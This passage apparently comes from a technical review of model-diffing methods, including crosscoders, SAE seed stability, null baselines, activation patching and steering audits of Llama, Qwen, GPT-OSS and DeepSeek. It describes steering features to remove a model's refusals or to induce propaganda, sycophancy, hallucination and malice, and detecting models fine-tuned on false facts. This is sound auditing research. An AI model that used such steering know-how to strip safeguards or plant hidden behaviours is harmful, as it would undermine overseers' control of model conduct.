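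A training choice can raise the percentage of features that recur across seeds mainly by removing features. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) added a small penalty on the size of an SAE's weights. In TopK dictionaries of Pythia-70M, the share of live features that recurred across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But in one setting the penalty also cut the number of live features from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of shared features there would have risen from at most about 330 to roughly 600, a far smaller relative increase than the increase in the percentage.

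Lan and colleagues also found that the similarity between two dictionaries of the same network varied widely across networks. Two dictionaries of a one-layer model trained on children's stories had an SVCCA score of 0.92 when paired by cosine, while two dictionaries of Pythia-70M averaged 0.376 when compared layer by layer. The seed effect has no standard size that can be subtracted from a result, so each comparison needs a baseline from its own networks and settings.

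### Unstable features and shared subspaces

If a feature in one dictionary has no match in another, the second dictionary could lack the information, or it could divide the same information along different directions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The dictionaries differed only in their random seeds.

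For each feature in one dictionary, Gerasimov and colleagues calculated the fraction of the other 95 that contained a feature with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. They call a feature stable if this fraction is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%. The type of dictionary made a large difference:

| Type of dictionary | Average active features | Stable | Unstable | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
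| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 81.0% | 0.3% | 83.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 52.2% | 9.8% | 89.2% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 52.3% | 9.7% | 89.2% |

The L1 penalty, which causes many false model-specific features in crosscoders, gives the most reproducible dictionaries here, though they reconstruct less accurately. More training reduced the unstable share for TopK, but it was still about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

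To find out how much unstable features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues set the strengths of randomly chosen features to zero. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers removed four times as many unstable features. Removing them still harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions much less than removing stable features did. Unstable features also tended to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their explanations, compared with 11% for stable features.

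An unmatched feature is therefore more likely than a matched one to be unimportant to the network. But these results are averages over ordinary text. A feature for a rare kind of tumour could have almost no effect on average accuracy and still matter a lot for the few patients who have it.

Gerasimov and colleagues' explanation for much of the instability is that a dictionary can divide a region of activation space in several equally good ways. Suppose some activations lie in a plane, and one dictionary covers it with three directions, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Another uses 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can rebuild any point in the plane exactly, with at most two features active. For example, the point (1, 0) is the first dictionary's 0-degree feature with strength 1, or the second dictionary's 60-degree and 300-degree features with strength 1 each:

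(0.5, 0.87) + (0.5, −0.87) = (1, 0)

The closest directions in the two dictionaries are 60 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity is 0.5. With a matching threshold of 0.7, all six features would look specific to their own dictionary, even though the two dictionaries contain the same information.

Gerasimov and colleagues produced this effect in artificial data, using 32-dimensional activations built from 80 features pointing in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every dictionary, while each of the 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another one. In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one dictionary's unstable features also accounted well for those of other dictionaries.

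The GPT-2 result is less decisive than the artificial one because the unstable features spread over an effective 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions, and a random direction would already have around 60% of its squared length in a subspace that large. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises this way. Still, an analyst with many unmatched features in two networks that share coordinates should check whether the two sets of unmatched features span similar subspaces, and whether they overlap more than random directions would.

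They also ran the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Few of its features were stable across seeds, but many still got high scores for their written explanations, so the scores alone would not have shown that the procedure had failed.

### Three reference comparisons

Changing the dictionary's seed shows how much mismatch the dictionary introduces. Networks trained on different groups of data usually also have different starting weights, so a fair test needs another comparison, between two networks trained on the same data. With invented percentages, the results might be:

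| Comparison | What differs | Features matched |
|---|---|---|
| One network, two dictionaries | Dictionary seed | 75% |
| Two networks, same data | Dictionary seed and network seed | 65% |
| Two networks, different data | Dictionary seed, network seed and data | 59% |

Only 6 of the 41 points of mismatch in the last row are evidence of an effect of the data. Of the other 35, 25 arise even with a single network, and 10 more arise when a second network is trained on the same data.

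The subtraction works only if all three comparisons use the same inputs, dictionary size, similarity measure and threshold. For separately trained networks, the similarity measure would normally have to be the correlation between activations. The groups should also be the same size. If one has 1,251 scans and another has 99, the analyst could train each network on 99 scans from its group.

A single pair of networks per row isn't enough either. If other pairs trained on the same data matched anywhere from 58% to 70% of their features, a result of 59% for different data would be unremarkable. With four networks per group, the analyst can compare the average match within groups with the average match between them, then recalculate this gap for every other way of dividing the networks into two groups of four. There are 35 possible divisions, so if the data made no difference, the real one would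 have a 1 in 35 chance of producing the largest gap. With two networks per group, there are only three divisions, and that chance rises to 1 in 3.

*Towards Universality* made similar comparisons with real models, but its last comparison changed the architecture instead of the data. The correlation between each Pythia feature and its best match averaged 0.81 with new dictionaries of the same Pythia model, 0.76 with a Pythia model trained from a different seed, and 0.74 with Mamba. Mamba's average is 0.26 below a perfect score of 1, but only 0.02 below the average for the Pythia model with a different seed.

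The paper also reports this difference for individual features, subtracting each Pythia feature's best correlation in the retrained Pythia from its best correlation in Mamba. This helps because features with complex meanings tend to match less closely in any network. A feature that matches well in the retrained Pythia but poorly in Mamba is a much better candidate for being specific to Pythia's architecture than one that matches poorly in both. For over 60% of features, the difference was close to zero.

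The same calculation would work for groups of data, such as the brain scans, if there were a second adult network.

### Different designs trained on the same data

The comparison of a dense model with a mixture of experts shows how many model-specific features can appear without any difference in data. Chaudhari and colleagues trained both models on the same dataset of about 1 billion tokens, divided equally between scientific papers, computer code and simple English stories. Both models had five layers, went through the data twice, and used the same number of parameters for each token. The crosscoder sorted its features as follows:

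| Category | Features | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to the dense model | 3,226 | 14% |
| Specific to the mixture of experts | 910 | 4% |
| Shared | 18,940 | 82% |

If the two models had been trained on different data, it would have been tempting to attribute the 4,136 model-specific features to that.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the models' different designs, though design is the obvious explanation for these features. Chaudhari and colleagues report no comparison between two dense models with different seeds, so some of the features may come from random initialization. They also gave the mixture of experts an extra training objective, which spreads tokens more evenly among its subnetworks.

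Chance is a less plausible explanation for why the dense model has 3.5 times as many specific features as the mixture of experts. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that the mixture of experts learns fewer, more specialised features. A difference in the typical size of the two models' activations could also skew the counts. The norm scores did not form three clear clusters, so a modest shift in them could move many features across a cut-off.

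### Scores without a baseline

A similarity score can be as hard to interpret as a count. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) matched 12,288 Mamba features to Pythia features by Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is. The best scores ranged from 0.234 to 0.411, and the paper calls those above 0.35 "aligned".

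What counts as a high score depends on how often the features are active. If two unrelated features are each active on a fraction p of tokens, they are both active on p² of them by chance, so the expected similarity is

p² ÷ (2p − p²) = p ÷ (2 − p)

For features active on 1% of tokens, the score expected by chance is 0.005, so a score of 0.35 would be strong evidence of a real match. For features active on 40% of tokens, the score expected by chance is 0.25, which is within the range the paper observed. Choosing the best match from thousands of candidates raises the chance level further. The paper states that it had no baseline distribution, calls its categories descriptive, and leaves a comparison with random pairs to future work.

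### The shuffled comparison in ChronoLens

ChronoLens, the study of parliamentary speech by Bhatia and colleagues, estimates how much difference would arise by chance by repeating the analysis on shuffled data. The texts come from English, German, Italian, Polish and Turkish sources and cover 1803 to 2026. Bhatia and colleagues analyse four frozen language models separately, averaging each model's activations over the words of a sentence to get one vector per sentence.

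For comparisons between languages, each set contains five sentences, one from each language. The sentences in a set are similar in length and, according to the paper's appendix, in broad policy topic, but they aren't translations. A crosscoder encodes each set into one list of feature strengths and reconstructs the five sentence vectors with five decoders. For comparisons over time, the sentences in a set are all in the same language, and each comes from a different period.

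Bhatia and colleagues call a feature specific to a language or period if its longest decoder direction is at least four times as long as its second longest. They then apply Latent Scaling and reclassify the feature as shared if its direction also explains activations from the other languages or periods.

Bhatia and colleagues train the null crosscoder in the same way as the real one, except that they fill every position in a set from the pooled sentences, so the "English" position may hold a sentence in any of the five languages. The positions then have no systematic differences, and any feature specific to one of them comes from chance or from the method. The real crosscoder must have at least twice as many specific features as the null one, and enough usable features overall. If it doesn't, they conclude that the division into shared and specific features is unsupported, not that the languages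 or periods are alike.

This is a better safeguard than most studies have, but a crosscoder can pass it and still have many false positives. Suppose the real crosscoder has 200 specific features and the null has 100. The real one passes, yet up to half of its specific features could be ones that appear without any real difference, and the test doesn't identify which ones. Bhatia and colleagues also don't report the two counts, so readers can't tell by how much their crosscoders passed. Several shuffles would be better than one, since the null count will vary between runs too.

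The small number of distinct sentences is another reason for caution. Each crosscoder trains on sets drawn from a sample of 20,000 sets, but the comparison of languages has about 3,187 distinct sentences per language. The comparison of decades has about 293 per decade, so each sentence appears in an average of 68 sets. The dictionaries have at least 8,192 features, which gives them ample capacity to memorise individual sentences. Bhatia and colleagues hold back 10% of the sets for testing, but a held-out set can consist entirely of sentences that also appear in the training sets.

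Shuffling also can't identify the cause of a systematic difference. Errors from scanning documents are concentrated in the material from before 1949. Bhatia and colleagues filtered out the worst pages, but a feature for the remaining errors would be specific to the early periods and disappear when the periods were shuffled, just like a feature for old-fashioned grammar. Poor image quality in one group of brain scans would cause the same problem.

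Shuffling the inputs isn't enough when the networks were trained separately, because each has already learned from its own group's data. An analyst would have to pool the groups' training data, divide it at random into sets of the original sizes, and train new networks on those. This takes a lot of compute for large language models but is feasible for small image networks. Kassem and colleagues used a null that needs much less compute, two identical copies of a model, but it leaves out the variation from retraining. Jiralerspong and Bricken got varying results from different crosscoder seeds, which is another reason to repeat both the null and the real comparison.

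### Encoding unrelated sentences together

In an ordinary crosscoder, both models process the same text, so a shared feature is one that both use on the same inputs. In ChronoLens, one list of feature strengths must describe five unrelated sentences, which changes what "shared" and "specific" can mean.

Take just English and German, and suppose that half the sentences in each language are questions. Write 1 for a question and 0 for anything else. If the pairing is random, the four possible combinations are equally common. Two features, one for each language, could reconstruct them all exactly, but suppose the crosscoder has room for only one. It could use an English-only feature and always guess 0.5 for German, or it could use a shared feature whose strength is the number of questions in the pair:

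| English, German | Reconstruction with an English-only feature | Reconstruction with a shared feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1, 0.5 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 0, 0 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

The total squared error is 1 in both cases, so reconstruction alone doesn't favor either. The crosscoder could therefore label the feature English-specific even if the frozen model represents questions identically in both languages. With translated pairs, only the first and last rows would occur, so the shared feature would have no error, while the English-only feature would still get German wrong by 0.5 each time.

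The null crosscoder has the same ambiguity because its sentences are also unrelated, so its count of specific features should include some of these false ones. Comparing with the null is therefore more useful than looking at the raw count, but it doesn't make the label on any single feature reliable. Features that look shared may also result from how the sentences were matched, because the sentences in a set mainly share length and broad topic.

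The features do seem to capture something about language. Bhatia and colleagues measured how far each language's average feature strengths moved from decade to decade and compared this with direct measurements of changes in grammar, topic and types of statement. The correlation was 0.72 for the crosscoder and 0.28 for an SAE trained on all the languages together. This supports using the crosscoder to track change within a language, but it is much weaker support for the division into shared and specific features. That division would be easier to trust if the crosscoder had learned it from translated sentences.

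## Testing whether a feature affects behaviour

A dictionary learns a feature because it helps reconstruct a layer's activations. This training doesn't depend on how the rest of the network uses the feature, so a feature can be truly specific to one model and still have no effect on that model's output.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the next layer computes 3 times the first plus 0 times the second. One model has a pattern of its own that adds (0, 2) to the activation on some inputs. A crosscoder that left this pattern out would add 4 to its squared error on each of those inputs, so the pattern will probably get a feature. But the next layer multiplies the second neuron by 0, so removing the pattern would not change that layer's output.

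An interpretable feature may have little effect on a model's answers. Later layers may respond only weakly to its direction, or other directions may carry the same information. The feature may also detect a topic without controlling the model's answers about it. Jiralerspong and Bricken found two features, one for the origins of COVID-19 in Qwen and one for Native American history in Llama, that were easy to interpret but had no consistent effect on the models' answers. They suspect that such features are fragments or correlates of broader features that do have an effect.

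To test whether a feature affects behaviour, researchers have to change the feature in a running model and look at the output, as the brain-scan study did with its tumour features.

### Patching chat features into a base model

Minder and colleagues asked whether chat-specific features could turn Gemma's base model into something like its chat model. They used 512 conversations, with requests from an existing dataset and replies written by the chat model. At layer 13 they took the base model's activation and added the chat directions of a chosen set of features:

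patched activation = base activation + sum of (strength × chat direction)

They then ran the patched activation through the chat model's remaining layers and compared the resulting predictions with the chat model's own, as in the earlier test of difference SAEs.

They measured the distance with KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If p is the probability that the patched model gives to a possible next token and q is the chat model's, the divergence is the sum of p × log(p ÷ q) over all tokens, which is zero when the two agree. With only two possible tokens, patched probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and chat probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, it is

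0.8 × log 1.6 + 0.2 × log 0.4 ≈ 0.19

With unpatched base activations, the divergence was more than three times as high near the start of a reply as over the whole reply. The start of a reply determines whether the model answers or refuses, so results for nine tokens there are reported separately.

The most complete patch replaced every feature's base direction with its chat direction and left only the base model's reconstruction error in place. It reduced the divergence by 59% over whole replies and by 78% over the first nine tokens. The results were almost the same for the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders.

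The opposite patch kept the base model's features and added the chat model's reconstruction error, which is everything the dictionary did not capture. Over whole replies, this patch worked slightly better than patching the features, but over the first nine tokens it was worse by a factor of more than two. The dictionary therefore captures the opening of a reply much better than the rest.

To test the norm score, Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK features most skewed towards the chat model and split them in half by score. The higher-scoring half reduced the divergence over the first nine tokens by 50%, and the lower-scoring half reduced it by 6%. So in this crosscoder, a feature's decoder lengths are a useful guide to whether it affects behaviour.

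In the L1 crosscoder, the half of the features with higher norm scores did no better than the lower half, and sometimes did worse. One reason may be that all the L1 features tested counted as chat-only, so their scores varied little, while most of the BatchTopK features scored lower. But ranking the same L1 features by Latent Scaling did separate effective ones from ineffective ones, so they differed in importance in a way the norm score didn't capture. Over the first nine tokens, the better half in this ranking almost matched BatchTopK's better half.

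A second run of the L1 experiment, on 700,000 tokens of real chatbot conversations, gave similar results, although Gemma had not written those replies.

These patches test about 1,600 features at a time, so they give little evidence about any single feature, because a set can work well even if many of its features have no effect. The method also requires the chat model's later layers to work with the base model's activations, which rules it out for most separately trained networks.

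### Markers between the turns of a chat

About 40% of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features are active mainly on template tokens, the markers between chat turns. These tokens come just before the reply, and later layers can attend to them while the model generates it, so they are a convenient place to store a summary of the request.

Minder and colleagues tested this by using the chat model's full activation at the markers and the base model's everywhere else. The divergence was 0.239 over whole replies and 0.507 over the first nine tokens, which is as good as or slightly better than the result with the most chat-specific half of the features. They excluded the first token of each reply from all these measurements. The last marker predicts that token directly, so copying the chat model's activation at that marker would have made the test too easy.

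They conclude that much of the chat behaviour is concentrated at the markers. But the earlier replication found that Gemma's base model often malfunctions when given the official chat format. Some of the improvement may therefore come from repairing activations that the base model handles badly, rather than from adding specific information such as a reason to refuse. Repeating the test with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels would help separate these explanations.

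The features distinguish between related prompts. One had a strength of 57 when a user asked the model when it had been scared, but only 16 when the question was about people in general. Another, a refusal feature, was strongly active on a statement of dislike for French people but inactive on a request for bomb-making instructions, which activates a different refusal feature. These examples show what activates each feature. Testing a feature's effect on behaviour would require changing that feature alone.

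### Steering one feature at a time

Jiralerspong and Bricken did this by steering. They added a multiple of a feature's direction to the activation at every token while the model wrote its answer:

steered activation = activation + α × (feature's highest recorded strength) × direction

Setting α = 1 adds the feature at the highest strength it reached in the training data. Negative values of α subtract it.

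For each behaviour, the researchers wrote 30 prompts, generated an answer to each at a range of settings, and had Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus rate the answers from 1 to 5. Claude also rated coherence, because steering too hard turns any model's output into nonsense. The paper reports the ratings as percentages, so a rating of 1 appears as 20%.

Even α = 1 is far from normal operation, because steering adds the feature's maximum recorded activation at every token. In ordinary text, a feature is active on only a few tokens, usually well below that maximum. Some tests used α = 4 or even 10. At α = 3, steering with Qwen's Taiwan feature made the model declare that it, the model, was the only legitimate government of China. The direction is clearly related to Chinese claims about Taiwan, but we can infer little from that answer about how Qwen uses the feature without steering.

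A less obvious problem with subtraction is that it can push a feature's strength below zero, which is impossible in the dictionary. If a feature is active at 0.4 of its record strength on one token and inactive on the next, steering with α = −1.5 takes these values to −1.1 and −1.5. Setting the strength to zero on each token would be a cleaner way to test whether the model relies on the feature.

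### An audit of four models

Jiralerspong and Bricken audited both of their model pairs. One paired Llama with Qwen, and the other paired GPT-OSS with a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its larger R1 model. In both comparisons, they reserved 5% of the dictionary for each model.

Claude wrote an explanation of each feature. The feature counted as interpretable if Claude, using only the explanation, could tell activating texts from random ones at least 80% of the time. Claude also flagged features that might relate to harm, bias, censorship, deception and similar concerns, and the researchers looked for those with clear effects under steering:

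| Model | Active and interpretable | Flagged | Highlighted after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 4,133 | 351 | 1 |
| Qwen | 5,129 | 251 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS | 5,455 | 276 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 5,376 | 185 | 1 |

The audit highlights eight of about 20,000 interpretable features. Jiralerspong and Bricken state that most of the features their method marks as exclusive do not capture a meaningful difference in behaviour. They recommend using the method as a screening tool, followed by steering and other checks.

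Anthropic presents the method as a way to find "unknown unknowns", which tests written by people can miss. The crosscoder learns its features without a hypothesis, but people wrote the list of concerns in the screening prompt. A difference that looked harmless to Claude would not have reached the steering stage.

**Chinese Communist Party alignment.** Without steering, Qwen declined to explain the significance of 4 June 1989. With the feature subtracted, it described the protests and their suppression by the military. With the feature added, it defended the government's actions as a way to maintain stability. Over the 30 prompts, Qwen's alignment rating rose and fell with the steering setting, while its answers stayed coherent. The same test had little effect on Llama. Three narrower Qwen features, for Hong Kong, Taiwan and Chinese lending abroad, produced pro-government statements even in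 answer to "What's on your mind?".

The rating scale combines two behaviours, scoring a smooth refusal to discuss a sensitive topic as 3 and open propaganda as 5. A change in the average could therefore mean fewer refusals, less propaganda or both, and an auditor would probably want to know which.

The feature's name comes from its effect under steering. Claude's explanation, based on the texts that activate the feature, was about Chinese human rights issues, dissent and persecution. The feature may respond to sensitive subjects and cause later layers to give the approved answer. To check that it was not a general propaganda feature, the researchers steered Qwen on controversies in other countries, and Qwen began to talk about the Communist Party. This supports the name, although such off-topic answers are also a sign of steering too strongly.

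**American exceptionalism.** When asked which nation was the pinnacle of human achievement, unsteered Llama suggested Singapore, Norway, Switzerland, Finland and Canada. With α = 0.5, it ranked the United States first in many fields. At high values of α, Llama talked about the United States even when asked to describe China, India or Italy. Qwen's rating stayed at the minimum under steering.

Subtracting this feature had no interpretable effect on Llama. The evidence shows only that amplifying the feature can make Llama assert American superiority, which is weaker than Anthropic's claim that the feature controls Llama's tendency to do so. Subtraction may have had little to remove, since the unsteered answers were already fairly balanced. The evidence for a difference in ordinary behaviour is much stronger for the Chinese Communist Party feature, because the unsteered model refused and subtracting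 the feature ended the refusal.

**Copyright refusal.** GPT-OSS refused to write out song lyrics or the opening of a Harry Potter book. Subtracting the copyright refusal feature made it try to comply, but its answers became much less coherent and most of the supposed quotations were invented. The feature controls whether the model refuses, but subtracting it doesn't give access to memorised text. Adding the feature made the model treat harmless requests, such as one for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich recipe, as copyright problems. At a milder setting, GPT-OSS raised copyright concerns while reasoning about photosynthesis but still answered the question.

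The copyright refusal feature is the audit's best example of discovery, because Jiralerspong and Bricken had not known that the models differed in copyright refusals. They had expected to find something like the Chinese Communist Party feature, since earlier research had already found that a DeepSeek model refused to discuss politically sensitive topics. Anthropic reports that the DeepSeek model readily attempts to produce copyrighted material when asked, so the copyright feature does correspond to a difference between the unsteered models.

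The other highlighted GPT-OSS feature made the model refer to itself as ChatGPT, but reliably only at settings where its answers had already lost coherence. The DeepSeek model had a Chinese Communist Party feature much like Qwen's. Anthropic takes this to confirm that the method finds similar behaviours across models, but the two models are closely related, and the DeepSeek model may have got the feature from Qwen. A Chinese model not derived from Qwen would be a better test.

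### Carrying a feature into the other model

An effect on one model does not show that the feature is exclusive to it. The other model may have a similar direction that the crosscoder failed to match, especially if the feature comes from a reserved part of the dictionary. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore devised an exclusivity score that does not depend on the crosscoder's matching:

1. Train a linear map that predicts one model's activations from the other's, and another map for the reverse direction.
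2. Use the map to translate the feature's direction into the other model.
3. Steer the first model with the original direction and the second with the translation, at settings from 0 to 10, on three open-ended prompts such as "Tell me something".
4. Have Claude rate from 1 to 5 how similar the effects are, ignoring any loss of coherence.
5. Subtract the rating from 6.

A score of 5 means the effect did not carry over, and a score of 1 means it carried over almost perfectly. The test excludes features with no clear effect on their own model, since the comparison would be meaningless for them. All the main political features scored 5, as did the three highlighted features from the second comparison. Features from reserved parts of the dictionary scored 5 more often than the most one-sided features of a standard crosscoder, many of which scored 1.

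A score of 5 can be weak evidence that the other model lacks a concept. Other features with this score include Llama features for hiking trails and severe winter weather, and Qwen features for leap years and marriage customs involving dowries, though Llama can surely discuss leap years. Steering with another feature that scored 5 made Llama describe itself as a floating island resort, while the translated direction made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". This is hardly evidence that Qwen has no representation of floating islands.

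Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Qwen has a direction for Chinese Communist Party alignment with no direct linear counterpart in Llama, not that Llama lacks the concept. Llama could represent it in a different layer, or in a form that no linear map can recover.

Even the narrower claim depends on how accurate the map is. Training minimises the average error over a large sample of text, so the map may be inaccurate for a direction that is rarely active. A counterpart could then exist even though the translated direction doesn't match it.

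The formula in the paper's appendix suggests another reason why translations might fail. It multiplies the feature's direction by a matrix W and then adds a constant vector b. The constant belongs in a prediction of a whole activation, but a feature's direction represents a change from one activation to another, and the constant cancels out of any such change:

(W(x + d) + b) − (Wx + b) = Wd

Suppose W leaves directions unchanged, b is (0, 3) and the feature's direction is (1, 0). The correct translation is (1, 0), but the printed formula gives (1, 3), and the cosine similarity between the two is only 0.32. The formula would add the same irrelevant component to every translated feature, so shared features could look exclusive.

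In three of the paper's five worked examples, steering Qwen with quite different translated features led to similar repetition about "the user". A component shared by those features could cause this, but so could the way Qwen breaks down under heavy steering. The problem disappears if the researchers' code leaves out the constant, or if the constant is small.

Steering effects can carry over between these models. Jiralerspong and Bricken took directions for evil, hallucinating and sycophantic behaviour that they had found in Llama without using the crosscoder. For each direction, they selected the ten shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to it and averaged those features' Qwen directions, giving more weight to the closer matches. When steered with these averages, Qwen flattered users, invented Nobel Prize winners or expressed malice much as Llama had. No single feature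 was a good match, with cosine similarities of at most 0.38, so the effect depended on combining several.

This is good evidence that the shared part of the dictionary is aligned. It also suggests a harder test for the exclusive part, which is to try to build a direction in Llama that produces Communist Party rhetoric, for example by contrasting answers with and without that rhetoric. If this worked, Llama would have a counterpart that the linear map had missed.

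In the audit, Claude explained the features, flagged the interesting ones, judged their effects and rated their similarity between models, so a systematic error in its judgement could affect several results that look independent. The researchers checked 25 of the similarity ratings by hand. Even if all 25 had been right, the true error rate could plausibly have been as high as 11%. Claude was also told to ignore gibberish when comparing the models. This makes sense for separating meaning from fluency, but it means Claude looks for themes in text that has almost none. Mixing in answers steered with random directions, without telling Claude which they were, would be a useful check.

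### How often the same features reappear

The paper gives two accounts of how reliably its method finds American exceptionalism. In the results, the feature appears in two of three runs, and in the discussion of limitations it appears in four of five. A table in the appendix shows that both are correct. The first account counts only the three runs with different random seeds and 5% of the dictionary reserved for each model. The second adds one run with 1% reserved and one with 3%:

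| Feature | Three seeds at 5% | All five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party alignment | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 |
| American exceptionalism | 2 of 3 | 4 of 5 |
| Chinese lending abroad | 2 of 3 | 3 of 5 |
| Hong Kong | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Taiwan | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |

Anthropic gives only the five-run figures for the first two features and calls the findings "reasonably consistent". The three-seed figures are more relevant to someone planning to run the method once with 5% reserved, because only the seed changes between those runs. Three runs are too few to estimate a rate precisely, but one of them missed a feature that the paper presents as a main result.

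The counts also depend on what qualifies as the same feature. In one run, the feature counted as Chinese Communist Party alignment responded to Chinese human rights issues and dissent. In another, it responded to authoritarian governments in general, with an emphasis on communist ones, and in the 3% run it responded to both China and North Korea. The 3% run's version of American exceptionalism responded to persuasive political language, particularly strong claims about the United States. These descriptions suggest that the runs found related features, but features with similar descriptions may affect behaviour differently. Steering with each run's version on the same 30 prompts would show whether the effect recurs as often as the label does.

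## When a simpler comparison does as well

Training a crosscoder takes a lot of computing, and its features then need a lot of screening, as in the audit by Jiralerspong and Bricken. Several simpler comparisons take far less work, and some need no training.

### Comparing what the models write

The simplest option is to compare the models' answers and ignore their internals. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested two ways to do this. Both models in each pair answered the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

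In the first method, a language model reads the two answers to each prompt and lists how they differ. A clustering program groups similar differences, and the language model sums up each group as a hypothesis, such as "Model A gives shorter answers". The method drops any group in which fewer than 65% of the differences point to the same model.

The second method uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, rather than on the models being compared. The reader processes the answers, and the SAE identifies which features are active on each. The features whose frequency differs most between the two sets of answers become the hypotheses. Kempf and colleagues adapted this method from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The method compares texts, so its results are only indirect evidence about crosscoders, which compare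 the networks' own activations.

There were three pairs of models:

- Qwen2.5 7B and a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice
- Gemma 2 9B and a copy fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman
- the stable and preview versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite

Kempf and colleagues wanted hypotheses that generalise, are interesting and have a useful level of abstraction. To test generalisation, they used 500 new prompts to measure each hypothesis's frequency (how often the behaviour appears) and accuracy (how often, when it appears, it is stronger in the predicted model). Three language models rated interestingness and abstraction from 1 to 5. A hypothesis about a punctuation mark rates low on abstraction, and one about giving harmful advice rates high.

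Frequency and accuracy need separate scores because a combined one can mislead. Jiang and colleagues used a measure similar to

frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

A hypothesis that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right scores 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. One that applies to every prompt but is right only 55% of the time, barely better than chance, gets the same score, 1 × 0.1 = 0.1.

The average scores were close on everything except abstraction:

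| Measure | Language model reads the answers | SAE applied to the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Qwen and Gemma | Above 87% | Above 87% |
| Accuracy, Gemini | 63.4% | 72.3% |
| Frequency, Gemma | 48.4% | 61.4% |
| Interestingness, Qwen | 2.24 | 2.71 |
| Abstraction, range over the three pairs | 3.8 to 4.3 | 2.4 to 3.5 |

Only the language model detected the drop in the fine-tuned Qwen's average answer length, from 496 tokens to 68. The SAE was better at detecting small, exact changes. It explicitly detected the Gemini preview's greater use of mathematical notation, and it described the preview's tables by the characters used to draw them. The share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

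More abstract hypotheses aren't always more useful. For Qwen's harmful advice, the language model's hypothesis was completely accurate but applied to only 3.4% of prompts. The closest SAE hypothesis, which also covered overconfident advice, applied to 17.2% with 96.5% accuracy, and the raters found it more interesting.

Jiang and colleagues had reached a conclusion more favourable to SAEs. Their SAE method found bigger differences than two language-model baselines, which used two to eight times as many tokens. That count leaves out training the dictionary, since the company Goodfire had already published one, but an analyst can reuse the same dictionary on text from any model. The disagreement probably comes partly from Kempf and colleagues' improved baselines and partly from the combined score.

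Neither method discovered that the fine-tuned Gemma assumed its user was a woman. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts gave much opportunity for this assumption to appear, and even there, each model made it in fewer than 7% of answers. Kempf and colleagues suggest that access to the model's internals might have revealed it, but they did not test this.

Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* replaces the fixed prompts with an agent that writes its own and follows up on the models' responses. The agent rarely reported a difference between two identical models. On real pairs, it found oddities that few people would think to test for, such as Gemini 3 Flash's tendency to name the hero of a short story "Elias Thorne". It missed the Gemma model's assumption about gender but correctly reported that the model's answers had become shorter and plainer.

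### Averaging the difference in activations

If one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, an analyst can subtract one model's activations from the other's and examine the average difference. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues do this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) and call the method the Activation Difference Lens. They run both models on 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the fine-tuning, take the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens, and average the difference at each position.

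Suppose the differences on three texts are (0.5, 1.2), (0.5, −1.0) and (0.5, −0.2). Their average is (0.5, 0). Averaging keeps the shift that occurs on every text and cancels the changes that vary from text to text. It would also hide a rare change, because a shift of length 5 on one text in a thousand moves the average by only 0.005.

To interpret the average, they insert it into a short prompt that repeats words and record which words the model predicts next. For a Gemma model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the top predictions included "Culinary" and "masterful". When they steered the same model by adding the average while it was meant to write a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a cake-baking method instead.

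They then asked an agent built on GPT-5 to work out what each of 33 fine-tuned models had learned. Some agents saw the readings and steered answers, while others could only question the models. A second language model graded the agents' conclusions from 1 to 5:

| Agent's information | Prompts it could send to both models | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
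| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The 91% is a success rate for finding the broad goal. For the 20 models trained on false facts, a grade of 2 required identifying only the topic, such as cake baking, and higher grades required particular facts. Even so, the agent with activation differences and no prompts did far better than the one with 50 prompts and no activation differences.

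Minder, Dumas and colleagues regard this success as a warning about the test models. Every text in a narrow fine-tuning set has the same topic, so a model can lower its training loss by always representing that topic, even on unrelated text. When they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along the average direction with the original model's, all three models tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the shift was a form of overfitting.

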